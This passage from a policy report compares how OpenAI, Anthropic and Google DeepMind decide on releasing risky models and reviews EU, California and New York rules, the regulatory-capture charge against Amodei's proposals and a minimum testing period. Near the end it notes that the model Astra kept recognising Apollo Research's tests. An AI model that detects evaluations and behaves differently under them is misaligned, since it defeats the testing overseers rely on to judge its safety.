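OpenAI's conditions for releasing models have become more flexible. Fortune (2025) reported that until April 2025, the company said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The framework it adopted that month instead bases the decision on whether safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk, and lets OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a rival's release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again to cover training as well as release.

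Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic also considers its rivals, and it does not promise to delay a release when it is in a close race with a less careful one. It has sometimes been more cautious than the policy requires. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, and Dianne Penn, a senior product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Before a model that has reached one of these levels becomes generally available, staff write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body then decides whether the argument is good enough.

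The three companies use different terms, but each lets its own leaders decide whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's conditions depend most on what competitors do, so they are the hardest to predict in a close race. A reviewer can challenge a safety case step by step, which is harder to do with a list of scores. That advantage is much smaller if the only reviewers work for the company.

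### Legal limits on the decision

Laws in Europe and the United States limit this discretion, but mostly by requiring companies to assess risks and publish what they do.

| Rules | Start date | What the developer must do | Can an authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test the model, including with adversarial methods, and reduce serious risks | It doesn't approve models in advance, but it can order a company to restrict or withdraw one |
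| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report by the time of release | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can show that they comply with EU rules by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year. Signatories agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to report on it to the EU's AI Office, normally by the day of release. The AI Office may therefore first read about a risk when customers can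 already use the model.

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. It suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations, but doesn't make this a fixed minimum. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra.

Under California's law, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises little can therefore comply more easily. The New York legislature originally passed a stronger rule that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators later agreed to replace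 it with requirements much closer to California's.

These laws mostly don't cover everyday misuse. California's law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither refund fraud nor Grok's fake nudes would meet that threshold. The EU's new ban on systems that foreseeably produce such images is a much stronger limit on releasing those systems.

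The United States had no finished federal process for reviewing models before release when OpenAI delayed Astra. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration had briefed some companies on a draft. The draft did not yet settle how long a review would take, who would have access to the models or how much national security risk would be too much. Some members of Congress were also stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

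### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for much stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The rules would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

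David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Barez raised a similar worry in September, asking how outside evaluation could work without it.

It is reasonable to worry that required testing could favor large companies, because the cost would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If the tests cost $5 million, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. A large company might be willing to pay that to keep a rival out of the market.

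But the charge doesn't show that the rules are bad. Amodei's proposals are for leading developers, and a revenue threshold like California's $500 million would spare small ones. A power to block training would also threaten Anthropic's own plans. The details of the rules matter more than who suggested them, particularly who chooses the evaluators and whether the largest companies can influence what counts as a pass. A regulator that relied on the companies for its staff and test methods would be easy to capture, regardless of the law.

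### What a minimum testing period would do

A law could instead require every developer to test for a fixed time, such as 20 working days, before release. This would address the problem of companies losing customers when they test longer than their rivals. An inspector could also check dates much more easily than the quality of a test.

In the stopping-time model described earlier, each competing firm tested for seven days and left expected harm of about $250 million. A legally required delay of twenty working days, or 28 calendar days, would cut that harm to about $30 million if the firm tested just as intensively throughout. If it made only a quarter of the effort each day, the expected harm would still be about $250 million. The delay would give the firm less reason to hurry, but it could still save money on testers.

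A requirement for a minimum testing period would also need to give testers the version that the developer will release, enough computing power, and enough access to understand their results. The period should restart if the developer substantially changes the model or its safeguards, because the earlier results may not apply to the released product.

If every update required 28 days of testing, a company that found a dangerous jailbreak would have to leave it unfixed for that long. If small updates were exempt, a developer could avoid the test by splitting a large update into several small ones. A regulator could allow urgent safety fixes immediately and compare other updates with the last fully tested version, so that small changes are counted together.

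OpenAI released Astra about 19 working days after its first warning, so if outside testers had received the model on the day of the warning, the minimum would have delayed the launch by only about a day. Apollo would have had more than six times as long with the model. The extra time might not have solved Apollo's other problem, which was that Astra kept recognising the tests.

A minimum testing period can't make a company act on what testers find. If Virginia is right that the Musk companies removed Grok's safeguards on purpose, another month of testing would have changed little. A minimum period would most help developers that want to find problems but fear falling behind rivals while they test.
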